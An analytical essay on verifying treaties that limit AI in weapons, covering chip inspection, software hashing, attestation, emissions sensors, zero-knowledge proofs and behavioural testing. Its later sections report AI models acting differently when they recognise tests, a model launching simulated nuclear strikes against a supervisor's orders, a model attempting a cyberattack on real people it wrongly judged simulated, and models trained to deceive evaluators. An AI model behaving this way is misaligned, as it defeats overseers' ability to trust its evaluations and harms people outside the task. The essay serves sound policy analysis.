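The condition about connections is essential because an AI elsewhere on the drone can control a missile release that has no AI chip of its own. The AI might not be on board at all, since a drone can send its video to a computer on the ground and receive commands from there.

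Finding an AI chip does not prove a violation either, unless the treaty bans AI from the whole weapon. CSIS reports that the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that finds targets for Ukrainian strike drones, carries a Jetson Orin, a small AI computer made by Nvidia. The Vector's manufacturer, Quantum Systems, says it keeps human operators in the loop. A remotely operated strike drone could carry the same computer to navigate when an enemy jams its satellite signals.

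Ordinary processors cause the opposite problem, because they can run AI too. Mittelsteadt concedes that CPUs, though often slower, may be sufficient for small drones, so the absence of an AI chip would not be enough to rule out AI in those. He is more confident about large drones, which have to react quickly and whose owners can afford the best hardware. He adds that regulators may not need to worry about an autonomous weapon that is too slow to be a serious threat.

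The war in Ukraine has undermined that reassurance. Machine learning for specific tasks, such as homing in on a target, does not need much processing power, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). CSIS found that Ukrainian firms also train small models to run on cheap chips. Thousands of drones that can only recognise and hit a vehicle are still a serious threat.

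Inspectors may also have trouble recognising an AI chip. The Russian drone that Militarnyi describes runs on an Orange Pi 5, a miniature computer costing $120 to $150. Its main chip, the Rockchip RK3588, combines eight general-purpose processor cores with a unit for AI calculations. To learn this, an inspector would have to identify the exact model and look up its specifications. Mittelsteadt anticipates part of this difficulty and asks engineers to work out which features would identify an AI chip. Such a list would need frequent revision, and as more general-purpose chips come with an AI unit, inspectors would learn less about what a weapon does from finding such a chip in it.

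### The forecast about specialised chips

Mittelsteadt expected AI systems to become easier to identify. Citing the consultancy McKinsey, he wrote in 2021 that ASICs would make up 70% of the chips in AI systems within five years. Inspectors could then have identified most such systems by their chips.

Batra, Jacobson and colleagues (2018) made a narrower forecast for McKinsey in *Artificial-intelligence hardware*. They expected that by 2025 ASICs would have about 70% of the market for running AI models inside devices such as cars, and GPUs another 20%. In data centres, they expected CPUs to keep 50% of the equivalent market and ASICs to reach only 40%. The 70% figure is the relevant one for drones, but it is a share of the market's dollar value, not of all chips in AI systems.

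The drones that investigators have examined do not fit the forecast well. In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence found a Jetson Orin in a new version of the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone (Khrystoforov, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, 2025). It had previously found one in the Russian V2U, which can search for and strike targets autonomously. Nvidia confirmed that the modules recovered from drones used against Zaporizhzhia in 2026 were also Jetson Orins (The Insider, *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). Jetson Orins are civilian products that cost several hundred dollars and are widely available from resellers.

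A Jetson Orin does most of its AI work on a GPU, so it falls mainly into the forecast's 20% category. Other drones have no dedicated AI hardware. The New York Times reported at the end of 2025 that the software for autonomous functions often ran on off-the-shelf computers such as the Raspberry Pi, a cheap board popular with hobbyists. An inspector who found a Raspberry Pi would learn very little, since it has many uses unrelated to AI.

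These finds are not a representative sample, because investigators are more likely to publicise unusual hardware. But the wider market also changed more slowly than McKinsey expected. At the end of 2024, the research firm Omdia (2025) still expected the move away from GPUs as the main AI accelerator in local devices to happen in the future. Omdia's category of local devices was broader than McKinsey's and included personal computers.

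Whether a drone's AI chip is an ASIC or a GPU matters little to an inspector, because a Jetson is easy enough to recognise. The Raspberry Pi is a bigger problem for chip inspection, because it shows that a drone can have autonomous functions without a recognisable AI chip. The Jetson also appears in drones with very different degrees of human control. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian swarm drone with a Jetson module that reportedly selects its own targets and strikes without an operator's approval, whereas the Vector uses a Jetson for reconnaissance. Chip inspection can therefore help inspectors decide which weapons to examine more closely, but they would still have to trace the order to fire.

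### What it would cost to redesign weapons

Mittelsteadt accepts that most current weapons could not easily meet his requirements, because their subsystems are closely connected and were not designed with checkpoints in mind. But he argues that arms control has often required slow and difficult changes. For example, the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and was still destroying its chemical weapons when he wrote. He would introduce open zones gradually, as states develop new weapons.

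The comparison with chemical weapons shows that a government may accept decades of expensive work under a treaty. But inspectors could watch the chemical stocks shrink, whereas a rule that covered only new designs would leave every older drone unverifiable until it went out of service, which could take decades for a large aircraft.

Cheap drones change much faster. According to CSIS, Ukraine approved 140 uncrewed aircraft designs and configurations for military use in the first nine months of 2024, or about one every two days. Drone manufacturers could add a checkpoint sooner than the maker of a large aircraft could, but a treaty body would struggle to inspect so many designs.

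Ukraine's add-on modules might reduce that work, since one module fits many kinds of drone and inspectors could examine it once. However, a module smaller than a bar of soap may contain a camera, the recognition software and the software that steers the final attack, in which case a single chip would contain parts of both the open and closed zones.

Sending every instruction through one point may also slow the weapon down. Mittelsteadt acknowledges this and leaves governments to decide whether the extra transparency is worth the delay. For a single order to fire, the delay should be negligible, because a modern processor can check a digital signature within milliseconds, far faster than a human operator can react. It would matter more if the checkpoint had to examine a continuous stream of steering corrections. Waiting for a person to decide also takes time, but the duty of human command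 requires that wait whether or not the weapon is inspected.

Cybersecurity is a more serious concern. An open zone shows potential enemies how the part that fires the weapon works, and a flaw in a standard checkpoint could expose a whole fleet. Mittelsteadt replies that arms control usually involves trade-offs, and that giving up a little security in one area can improve it in another. This is true but does not help a commander whose drones an enemy has learned to disable. A better defence is that a well-designed signature system remains secure when everyone knows how it works, provided the keys stay secret. A short checkpoint program that experts from several countries have examined might also contain fewer flaws than a secret one. States would still be reluctant to rely on this reasoning for their own weapons.

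States would also have to agree on which subsystems to open. Mittelsteadt wants them to define standard open zones, and suggests labelling the parts, making them easy to reach and commenting the code. He advises opening as few subsystems as possible. He argues that if engineers know in advance that inspectors will see a part, they will keep secret technology out of it and seek their advantage elsewhere. That is plausible for a missile release but much less so for the steering software of a one-way drone, where the advantage lies in the part inspectors need to see. Companies would also have trade secrets to protect in that software.

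A government that wanted to reveal little would offer only the missile release and its checkpoint. Its rivals would have reason to ask for the console, the video link and, on a one-way drone, the steering software. Mittelsteadt proposes that countries research the designs jointly from the start, so that they trust the technical choices before they negotiate over them. Joint research could establish what inspectors could verify with each additional zone opened, but states would still have to agree on what counts as an order before deciding which parts to open.

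## Detecting later changes with devices both sides can trust

An inspector's findings apply only to the software examined, so Mittelsteadt proposes ways to detect later changes without rereading all the code. These methods show inspectors when they need to return, but they don't prevent changes.

### Hashing the software

In the simplest method, inspectors hash the weapon's code at the end of an inspection, keep the result, and hash the code again on a later visit. If the two hashes match, the findings of the first inspection still hold. Inspectors can also hash closed zones they have never read, because the hash does not reveal the code.

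The hash has to cover the model's weights and the system's settings as well as the program. A trained AI model consists of a program and a file of weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training. The weights largely determine what the model recognises, so a new weights file can change its behaviour even if the code stays the same. If a software switch is all that separates a remotely operated weapon from an autonomous one, as Gubrud and Altmann suggest, that switch may be a single value in a configuration file. A hash that leaves out this file will stay the same when someone changes that value.

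However, some files, such as routes and logs, must change with each mission, so a hash that included them would never match. At the first inspection, inspectors would need to establish that nothing in the excluded files can turn on an autonomous attack. A model's hash would also change if the model kept learning in the field, so a treaty that relied on hashing would have to require frozen weights.

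Inspectors also need a trustworthy way to compute the hash. If they rely on the weapon's computer to hash its own software, an altered program could store the old hash and return that instead. On the ground, inspectors could avoid this by reading the computer's storage with separate equipment, if the owner let them connect it.

Mittelsteadt also imagines a "hashing device" on the weapon that would occasionally hash the code and broadcast the result to an observer. In wartime, a broadcast would help an enemy locate the drone, so the device would probably have to store its results until the drone landed, which wouldn't work for drones that explode on their targets.

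Obfuscation is the weaker alternative to hashing. It scrambles a program so that it still runs but is hard for people to understand. Inspectors would keep a copy of the scrambled code and compare it with the code in the weapon on their next visit. But they could also study this working copy to learn what the software does and perhaps find flaws. Mittelsteadt cites an estimate from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that the best obfuscation techniques available when he wrote took about a day to crack. A hash allows the same comparison without handing over any code.

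### Secure start-up and signed attestation

Trusted hardware makes it harder for altered software to report an old hash as if it were newly computed. When the computer starts, it first runs a small program that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. Each program then checks the next before running it, up to the software that flies the drone.

In secure boot, each program checks the digital signature on the next and stops if the signature is wrong. This keeps out intruders, but treaty verification has to detect changes made by the weapon's owner, who may well hold the signing key. A state could sign its own autonomous software, and the weapon would start normally.

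Inspectors therefore need measured boot, which records what ran. The chip keeps a value in a protected register and updates it before each program starts:

```
new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)
```

Software can add to this register but cannot reset it without restarting the computer. If someone replaces any program in the chain, the final value will be different, and no later program can restore the expected one.

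An inspector reads the register by sending the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the register's value, using a secret key that never leaves the chip. The signed answer is called an attestation. The inspector checks the signature and compares the value with the one recorded at the last inspection. The random number is new each time, so the owner cannot resend an old answer.

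Commercial hardware already does much of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that has keys fused into it at manufacture, checks the signatures on its firmware at start-up and produces attestation reports. Nvidia designed these features for cloud computing, where many customers share the same machines.

An attestation describes only the chip that signed it. A state could leave an unaltered computer in the drone to answer inspectors while a second computer controlled the missile. To rule this out, inspectors would have to trace the wiring, as in an open-zone inspection, and then seal the compartment. Anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could also sign false answers on another machine. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies key theft as the main security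 problem for a related scheme in which chips report their own location. Finally, the register records what the computer loaded at start-up, so it does not change if someone exploits a flaw to alter a running program.

Signatures can also become insecure during a weapon's lifetime. Military aircraft often serve for decades, and Ansari notes that replacing a cryptographic method built into a chip's circuits means replacing the chip. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography and to make their algorithms easier to replace (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

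Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the new US post-quantum standards. The statement does not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether the weaknesses affect the signatures in existing attestation chips. A treaty would be safer if it required post-quantum signatures from the start and set out how the owner and the inspectors would jointly replace them.

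### Monitoring electromagnetic emissions

A sensor outside the computer could check for software changes without relying on data from the computer itself. Every processor gives off weak radio waves as it works, and their pattern depends on the instructions it is running. Mittelsteadt suggests that a state could allow a sensor near the weapon's computer after an inspection. The sensor would learn the normal patterns and send an alert if it later picked up an unfamiliar one, and inspectors would return to find out why.

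The proposal rests on an experiment funded partly by DARPA. In *IDEA*, Khan, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues (2019) set out to detect malware in equipment such as medical devices and industrial controllers. They recorded the emissions of an uninfected device running a trusted program, cut the recording into overlapping snippets of about five microseconds, and stored these as a dictionary, so the system needed no examples of malware. During monitoring, it matched each snippet of the new signal with the closest dictionary entry and raised an alarm if the fit stayed poor for long enough.

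The devices were much simpler than a drone's mission computer. For the main tests, the researchers ran three small programs on an Altera DE-1, a development board with a basic processor, and placed an antenna one to three metres away. They recorded 2,009 runs and infected 424 of them. Nearly all the infected runs contained code that flooded a network with data or encrypted a small block of data, as ransomware does. The researchers modified the program itself in only 22 runs.

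They also tested the Arduino UNO, a cheap hobbyist board, as the controller of a syringe pump, a soldering iron and a robotic arm. The system correctly classified all 25 clean and 25 infected runs for each machine.

Mittelsteadt summarises the result as detection more than 99% of the time, while Khan and colleagues report 100% detection with a false alarm rate below 1%. The 22 modified programs are the most relevant cases for a treaty, because a cheating owner would alter the weapon's own software. They were also the hardest to detect. To catch all of them, the system had to raise false alarms in up to 1% of clean runs for two of the programs and up to 12% for the third.

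The table applies both rates to a single check of 1,000 monitored vehicles. The last column assumes that the owner has altered one vehicle and that the sensor is certain to detect it.

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms among 1,000 vehicles | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 12% | about 120 | 1 in 121 |

With daily checks, even the 1% rate would produce about 3,650 false alarms a year. Continuous monitoring could be worse, because the rate applies to each run of a program. If errors were independent, a vehicle with a 1% rate would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in 100 runs. The perfect Arduino result is only slightly more reassuring, because it included only 75 clean runs. A system with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4% would have a 5% chance of producing no false alarms in 75 runs.

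Inspectors could wait for repeated alarms before responding. If each false alarm had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. But many errors would have a lasting cause. Mittelsteadt mentions that power lines and radar jammers could disturb the measurement, and that emissions change as circuits wear out. An ageing chip might therefore set off the alarm on every flight.

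Khan and colleagues added artificial noise to test its effect. They scored the system by the chance that it would rate a random infected run as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% would be no better than guessing. The score was 99.6% when the signal was 100 times as strong as the noise, 95% at ten times and 67% at about three times. The system filters out interference far from the processor's own frequency, but measurement would still be much harder on a drone packed with electronics and flying near jammers than in a laboratory.

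Larger programs are also harder to check because the dictionary has to cover nearly everything the software normally does, and a program with 20 nested yes-or-no choices can have more than a million possible paths. On a board running Linux, the researchers could reliably detect only insertions of roughly 800 instructions or more, compared with roughly 200 on the simpler board. They simulated the insertions on the Linux board by splicing in signals from another program. They left processors with several cores to future work, and the Orange Pi computer in the Russian drone that Militarnyi describes has eight cores.

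Code produces emissions only while it is running, so a dormant autonomous mode would produce no signal until someone used it. A hash of the full software, by contrast, would change as soon as someone installed the mode. A dishonest owner might also run the forbidden routine while the sensor was learning, so that its pattern entered the dictionary as normal. Khan and colleagues assume a trustworthy reference recording, but inspectors who have seen only the open zones cannot be sure they have one.

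The sensor might also expose secrets. Later research casts doubt on Mittelsteadt's expectation that emissions from a complex system would be too garbled to identify its algorithms, and would reveal little more than that something had changed. In *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) ran 15 well-known neural network designs on a Jetson Nano, from the same Nvidia family as the computers found in Russian drones, and could easily tell from the emissions which design was running. *BarraCUDA* (2023) reports that the GPUs in such small devices also leak a network's weights.

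A state would therefore have good reason to keep a foreign sensor away from its targeting computer. In principle, inspectors could use the same leak to spot a neural network running in a part of the weapon where they had found none. But Horváth and colleagues distinguished among known designs, which is easier than finding an unknown one its owner has tried to disguise.

### Legitimate updates

A patch that fixes a navigation fault changes the hash, just as adding a hidden autonomous mode would. Such patches are frequent in wartime because developers must keep adapting to new jamming. They probably outnumber even Ukraine's frequent new drone designs, since software is easier to change than an airframe. Mittelsteadt treats a hash mismatch as a signal to investigate but does not discuss routine updates.

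The treaty body could inspect the software again after each update. Identical copies have the same hash, so inspectors would need to examine each version only once and could then check the hash on individual drones. This might be manageable in peacetime. But if a new version appeared every two weeks and each took three weeks to examine, they would finish only 17 of the 26 versions released in a year, and the drones in use would almost always run software that nobody had inspected.

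Pre-approval would close this gap. The state would submit each version before installing it, and the treaty body would add its hash to a list of permitted versions. A government at war would be unlikely to accept this, because every patch would have to wait for approval, and a force facing a new kind of jamming would keep losing drones in the meantime.

As a compromise, the state could install the patch immediately, deposit its hash with the treaty body the same day and allow a review later. Inspectors could then determine which software a drone was running on a given date, though perhaps only after months of use. In either case, approval would be meaningful only if the reviewers could read the code. For a closed zone, the list would only record that the software had changed.

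Mittelsteadt mentions the option of hashing only the open zone, which seems the most workable approach for aircraft that carry separate missiles. The missile release and its checkpoint should rarely need new software, and engineers could update the navigation and recognition software every day without affecting the hash. A matching hash would show that the checkpoint still ran the program that refused firing orders from closed zones. Inspectors would still need seals or another look at the wiring to confirm that nobody had built a way around the checkpoint.

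The approach is much less useful for a drone that flies into its target, because the steering software has to be in the open zone and developers are likely to revise it often. The approach also fails under a performance standard, because the rule then concerns the AI in the closed zone.

Comparing successive hashes shows when code changed, even if the hashes reveal nothing about its content. Daley warns that a series of attestations from a data centre could disclose the pace of a laboratory's experiments, and that analysts may be able to learn more from stored data in future. Frequent hashes of a drone fleet's whole system would show how often a force updates its software and how quickly it reacts to an enemy's new jammer, but hashes of the open zone alone would reveal much less.

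### Who builds the instrument

Hashing devices and emissions sensors would sit inside or beside a weapon and handle secret data. If the treaty body supplied them, the owner would worry that they contained a hidden transmitter or stored more data than the parties had agreed. If the owner supplied them, inspectors would worry that they were rigged to always report compliance.

Nuclear inspectors had to solve a similar problem under the INF Treaty. Fujimoto and Benz describe a neutron detector, called Radiation Detection Equipment, that caused little disruption to missile operations. Its fairly crude measurement helped protect the owner. The pattern of neutrons outside the missile could distinguish the SS-20's three warheads from the SS-25's one while revealing little about how a warhead was built.

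Sometimes inspectors can answer the question only with a detailed measurement. An information barrier takes that measurement, compares it with an agreed criterion and shows inspectors only the result, for example as a green or red light. The United Kingdom and Norway began working together on information barriers in 2007. They had a real need for secrecy, because Britain could not share warhead designs with Norway, which had no nuclear weapons, without breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

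In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Britain and Norway swapped roles. The Norwegians played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and the British played inspectors from a state without nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. An information barrier measured gamma rays without showing the inspectors the underlying data. The two countries had designed it together, so neither had to rely on a sealed device supplied by the other.

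Agreement on a design does not prove that a particular unit follows it. One safeguard is to build more units than necessary and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. If a state had rigged five of 20 units and the inspectors opened five, the chance that they would miss every rigged one would be:

```
15/20 × 14/19 × 13/18 × 12/17 × 11/16 = 0.194
```

They would thus have about an 81% chance of opening at least one rigged unit. They would also have to recognise the fault, which is realistic for a simple circuit but not for a chip with billions of transistors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists comparing a scanned chip with its published design among the problems that researchers still have to solve. This difficulty is a strong reason to keep the device simple. Inspectors would also have to test units before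 they are used, since an owner would be reluctant to let them take away one that had already measured something secret.

In emissions monitoring, an information barrier could keep the dictionary and the raw signal inside the device, so that inspectors would see only whether the pattern had changed. This would address the leaks that Horváth and colleagues found, provided the owner trusted the device.

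It would be much harder to build an information barrier that reads secret software and reports whether an AI could fire the weapon, because the two sides have not agreed on a test for the device to apply.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a standard illustration, the owner of two balls that are identical except for their colour wants to convince a colour-blind inspector that the colours differ. The inspector holds the balls behind their back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. The owner has to say whether they were swapped. If the colours were the same, the owner could only guess, and would have a one-in-1,024 chance of being right ten times running. After enough rounds the inspector is convinced that the colours differ, but still does not know what they are.

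In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for nuclear warheads in *Nature*. The owner secretly loads each set of detectors with starting counts, chosen so that neutrons passing through a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same agreed total. Inspectors see only that total, so they learn nothing about the design. A fake would produce uneven totals. To stop the owner from adjusting the starting counts to suit a fake, the inspectors choose at random which loaded set to use on the warhead being tested and which to use on one they already trust. Unlike an electronic information barrier, the detectors never record the secret measurement in a readable form.

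For software, the owner would have to put the claim in mathematical form. If the treaty body had a list of permitted versions, the owner could prove that a drone's software was on the list without revealing which version it was, so inspectors would not learn how quickly the owner was updating the fleet. The owner might also prove that a new version differed from the last one only in its closed zones, much as Perry and Zhukov's system does for secret changes to warhead records.

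The computation a zero-knowledge proof requires depends on the claim being proved. Ansari reports that these proofs are too inefficient for checking how developers trained a large AI model. Proving that a hash is on a list takes far less computation. The harder problem is that a state could prove something true about a file that it never loads into the drone. Inspectors would still need a trustworthy attestation, or direct access to the drone's storage, to connect the file to the weapon. Daley adds that such a protocol can, under stated assumptions, limit what inspectors learn, but it does not determine how much remaining risk a government should accept.

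### From data centres to weapons in the field

Recent research on verification hardware mostly concerns the large data centres where companies train and run AI models. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they were to use. Inspectors could visit sites now, and attestation based on existing commercial chips needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Attestation that could withstand a state that holds the chip still needs research and development. The mechanisms a treaty would need most were generally the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop advanced controls built into chips, and another four years for the new chips to become widespread.

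Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about what is eventually possible. They describe six largely independent layers of verification for data centres, ranging from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes, and think that each could provide meaningful evidence on its own. But until research makes substantial progress, they expect that states could get around the layers that rely on chips or monitoring devices. Scher and Thiergart also found that most of the mechanisms they studied needed years of work, though inspectors with enough physical access could often do without the missing technology.

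Part of this research does not apply to weapons. In a data centre, inspectors could add up the declared use of the chips and check that too little capacity remained for a large secret project. The same check would reveal nothing on a drone, because a computer that already finds and tracks targets for an operator needs almost no extra capacity to attack without the operator.

Hardware security is also weaker in the field. Ansari cautions that protections designed for data centres may not work on small devices, since researchers keep finding flaws in the protected areas of embedded processors. Even the H100's security features do not protect it from physical attack. A state that owns the weapon can take its chip to a specialised laboratory and attack it for as long as it likes.

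Ansari argues that chips used to verify a treaty need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors could find later, as with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A state might alter one chip with an ion beam, but altering thousands this way would be impractical. The more serious danger is a backdoor built into every chip during design or manufacture. This worries both sides of a treaty, because a country that imports its chips would have to trust the supplier's government as well as the inspectors.

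The argument is weaker for drones than for data centres. Evidence of tampering is useful only if inspectors can examine the chip afterwards, and many drones never return from a mission. A state could alter some of its drones and report them lost. It could also leave the certified chip untouched and add a second computer, which would be much easier than attacking the chip.

Some of the data-centre ideas might work better on a weapon. Baker and colleagues propose devices, vetted by both sides, that would intercept data passing between AI chips and check it against what the owner had declared. In a data centre, these devices would have to analyse enormous flows of data, but a similar device on the line between a drone's mission computer and its missile release would monitor only a few commands. It could record each command for inspectors without blocking any, and engineers might be able to add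 it to existing aircraft. The owner would still have to let inspectors confirm that no other line led to the missile.

Whistleblowers and interviews need no new hardware and could cover weapons as well as data centres. Baker and colleagues point out that how well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Hiding a data centre would involve many workers, but a few programmers might be able to hide an autonomous mode.

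Large drones that return to base are the best candidates for these methods. Inspectors could read their storage directly, examine the seals and use attestation to reduce the number of visits. For cheap drones that fly only once, it would make more sense to inspect the software at the factory or depot and then check the software hashes on drones picked at random from storage. A unit could load different software after taking a drone to the front, and inspectors would probably never see that drone again.

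## Showing how the AI will behave

Under a performance standard, a state would have to show how its AI behaves, which engagement records and hashes cannot do. A record may prove that a person ordered an attack on a vehicle, and a hash may prove that the drone still runs the recognition software that inspectors saw in the spring. That software could still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier the first time the drone flies over a snow-covered town.

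Such software learns to recognise a troop carrier from statistical patterns in labelled pictures rather than from written rules, and these patterns may not hold in pictures of a different kind. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness and gives the example of a targeting model that trained on forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. More varied training does not fully solve the problem. A weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe may do badly in the tropics, because engineers keep adjusting it to suit the place where they test it.

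The difficulty differs between a drone's recogniser and a headquarters adviser. The recogniser is a small model that labels objects in camera images, for example as "tank", usually with a position and a confidence score. The adviser is a large language model, a much bigger model trained on text, that uses reports and questions to write summaries, target lists or plans. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list two advisers that had reached the demonstration stage by 2024, the American Defense Llama and the Chinese military's ChatBIT.

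An advisory system does not fire weapons, but it can influence which targets reach the operator. Inspectors who examined only the drone and its console would miss it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues would therefore subject both the drone and the advisory system to closer oversight. Their criteria cover any military system that cannot work without machine learning and that contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it.

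### Sharing test results

A state could give the treaty body its test results. Suppose the standard says that a recogniser may mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one in fewer than one case in 1,000. A recogniser that only just failed this standard would have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent trials without a mistake:

```
0.999^3,000 = 0.050
```

Completing 3,000 trials without a failure would therefore be fairly strong evidence, but only for conditions like those tested. The treaty body would want separate results for each terrain, season, time of day and type of camouflage. An enemy would want these results too, because they would show where the recogniser fails.

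An owner who saw the test pictures in advance could tune the recogniser to them, so the treaty body would have to choose the pictures and keep them secret until the test. The owner might use a zero-knowledge proof to show, without revealing the model's weights, that a model with a given hash achieved a given score. Baker and colleagues note that existing proofs of this kind do not hide a model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly sensitive. The treaty body would also need attestation to confirm that the drone was running the tested model.

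With these precautions, tests could provide useful evidence about an image-recognition system, because the examiners know the right answer for each picture. There is often no agreed right answer for an AI that advises a headquarters, because competent generals may disagree about the same plan.

Fujimoto and Benz base their doubts about verification mainly on evidence from language models. They cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five such models play national leaders in a simulated world, where they could choose actions from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five showed statistically significant escalation, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a 2025 experiment by Xu and colleagues on 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not remove the danger.

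Fujimoto and Benz conclude that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on current tests to verify compliance with rules such as a ban on military first strikes by AI, because the tests cannot establish what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it is able to do. Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. An AI adviser that recommended a disastrous attack in one out of every 1,000 simulated crises would have a 61% chance of recommending none in 500 simulations.

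Fujimoto and Benz go too far when they argue that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement if states deployed such models today. The treaty body can check a duty of human command without predicting what any model will do, because it only has to establish who gave the order. In the simulations, the models acted directly for their countries, whereas an officer still has to approve an AI adviser's recommendation. This protection is limited because Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect some commanders to defer to faulty AI advice.

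The models in both experiments are old, and newer ones might behave better. But the behaviour of newer models is also harder to verify, because they are better at recognising tests.

### Tests that the model recognises as tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models, published its latest findings on 2 December 2026 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's language model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

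This finding applies to the headquarters adviser. None of this research suggests that a drone's recogniser, which only assigns labels to images, can detect that it is being tested. However, *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that even compact language models recognise tests, mostly from the format of the prompt, so a drone that carried a language model to interpret its orders might have the same problem.

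An owner could also deliberately program a drone to recognize tests. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares this to malware that stays inactive in a test environment and acts only when it reaches a real target. A drone could apply strict limits whenever its satellite position matched the test range and relax them elsewhere. Inspectors could counter this by choosing the place and time of the test and by looking for such a switch in the ordinary code around the model.

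It is less clear how much language models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that invited cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same sentence, the previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

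In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and the direction depended on whether the statement was true. These results may be compatible with peralice's finding, because peralice's sentence also told the model what the benchmark measured.

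Anthropic's audits suggest that awareness of being tested changes how its models behave, but they do not measure the effect. A scoring system classified 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 as showing that this awareness had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about how the choices changed. A treaty body with equally little information could not correct a test score for this effect, because it would not know whether the effect had made the score better or worse.

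A verifier might have to report that it could reach no finding. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Both sides of a treaty between the United States and China would face this problem. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also detect evaluations.

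A model can also make the opposite mistake and take a real situation for a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. Armed forces make their exercises as realistic as they can, so an AI adviser at a headquarters could easily mistake a real crisis for a drill.

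### Opening the weights, training data and logs

Fujimoto and Benz propose that states agree on which parts of a military AI system inspectors may see, such as its weights, code, training data and logs, and on how to protect the secrets in them. They do not work out what inspectors could learn from each part.

Training data would be most useful to inspectors when the AI is a recogniser. If a state intends to use a drone in the desert and the training set contains no desert pictures, inspectors have found a serious weakness without running the model. They could also check how people labelled difficult cases, such as a farmer carrying a long tool. A varied training set would not prove that the model performs well, as the example of the weapon tested only in Europe shows. The pictures might reveal what the state's sensors can see, so inspectors might be allowed to view only a random sample,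 on the owner's premises.

An AI system that advises a military headquarters is trained on far more text than anyone could read, so inspectors would do better to ask for the much smaller set of examples that the armed forces used to adapt a general model to military work.

Inspectors with access to a model's weights could run as many tests as they liked and observe the model's internal activity, though interpretability research does not yet let them read its intentions from the weights. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use internal activity to separate test prompts from real-use prompts in all six models studied. The classifier scored above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is enough to raise suspicion but not to settle a dispute.

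Inspectors might also alter the model's internal activity during a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. This is close to the treaty problem, because the researchers had deliberately trained the model to deceive, as a government might. A government might go further and train its model to resist the adjustment. The government would also have to trust inspectors with the model's weights, and anyone who copied those would have the whole model.

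Logs record what a system did in real conditions, which no test can fully reproduce. Investigators could compare a recogniser's labels with what they later found on the ground and calculate its actual error rate, though only after the attacks. An adviser's logs would record what it recommended and how often officers agreed, but not why it made each recommendation. Fujimoto and Benz imagine a nuclear command system whose logs show that procedure was followed perfectly while the model's hidden reasoning moves towards a first strike.

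### Explanations of outputs

A state might offer explanations of an AI's individual decisions as evidence of how it will behave. For an image-recognition model, software can produce a heat map of the parts of an image that most influenced the label. The map might show that the model identified a tank by its turret, or that it relied on tracks in the surrounding snow. Such maps help engineers find faults, but a sensible map for one image does not guarantee that the model will make a sensible decision about the next.

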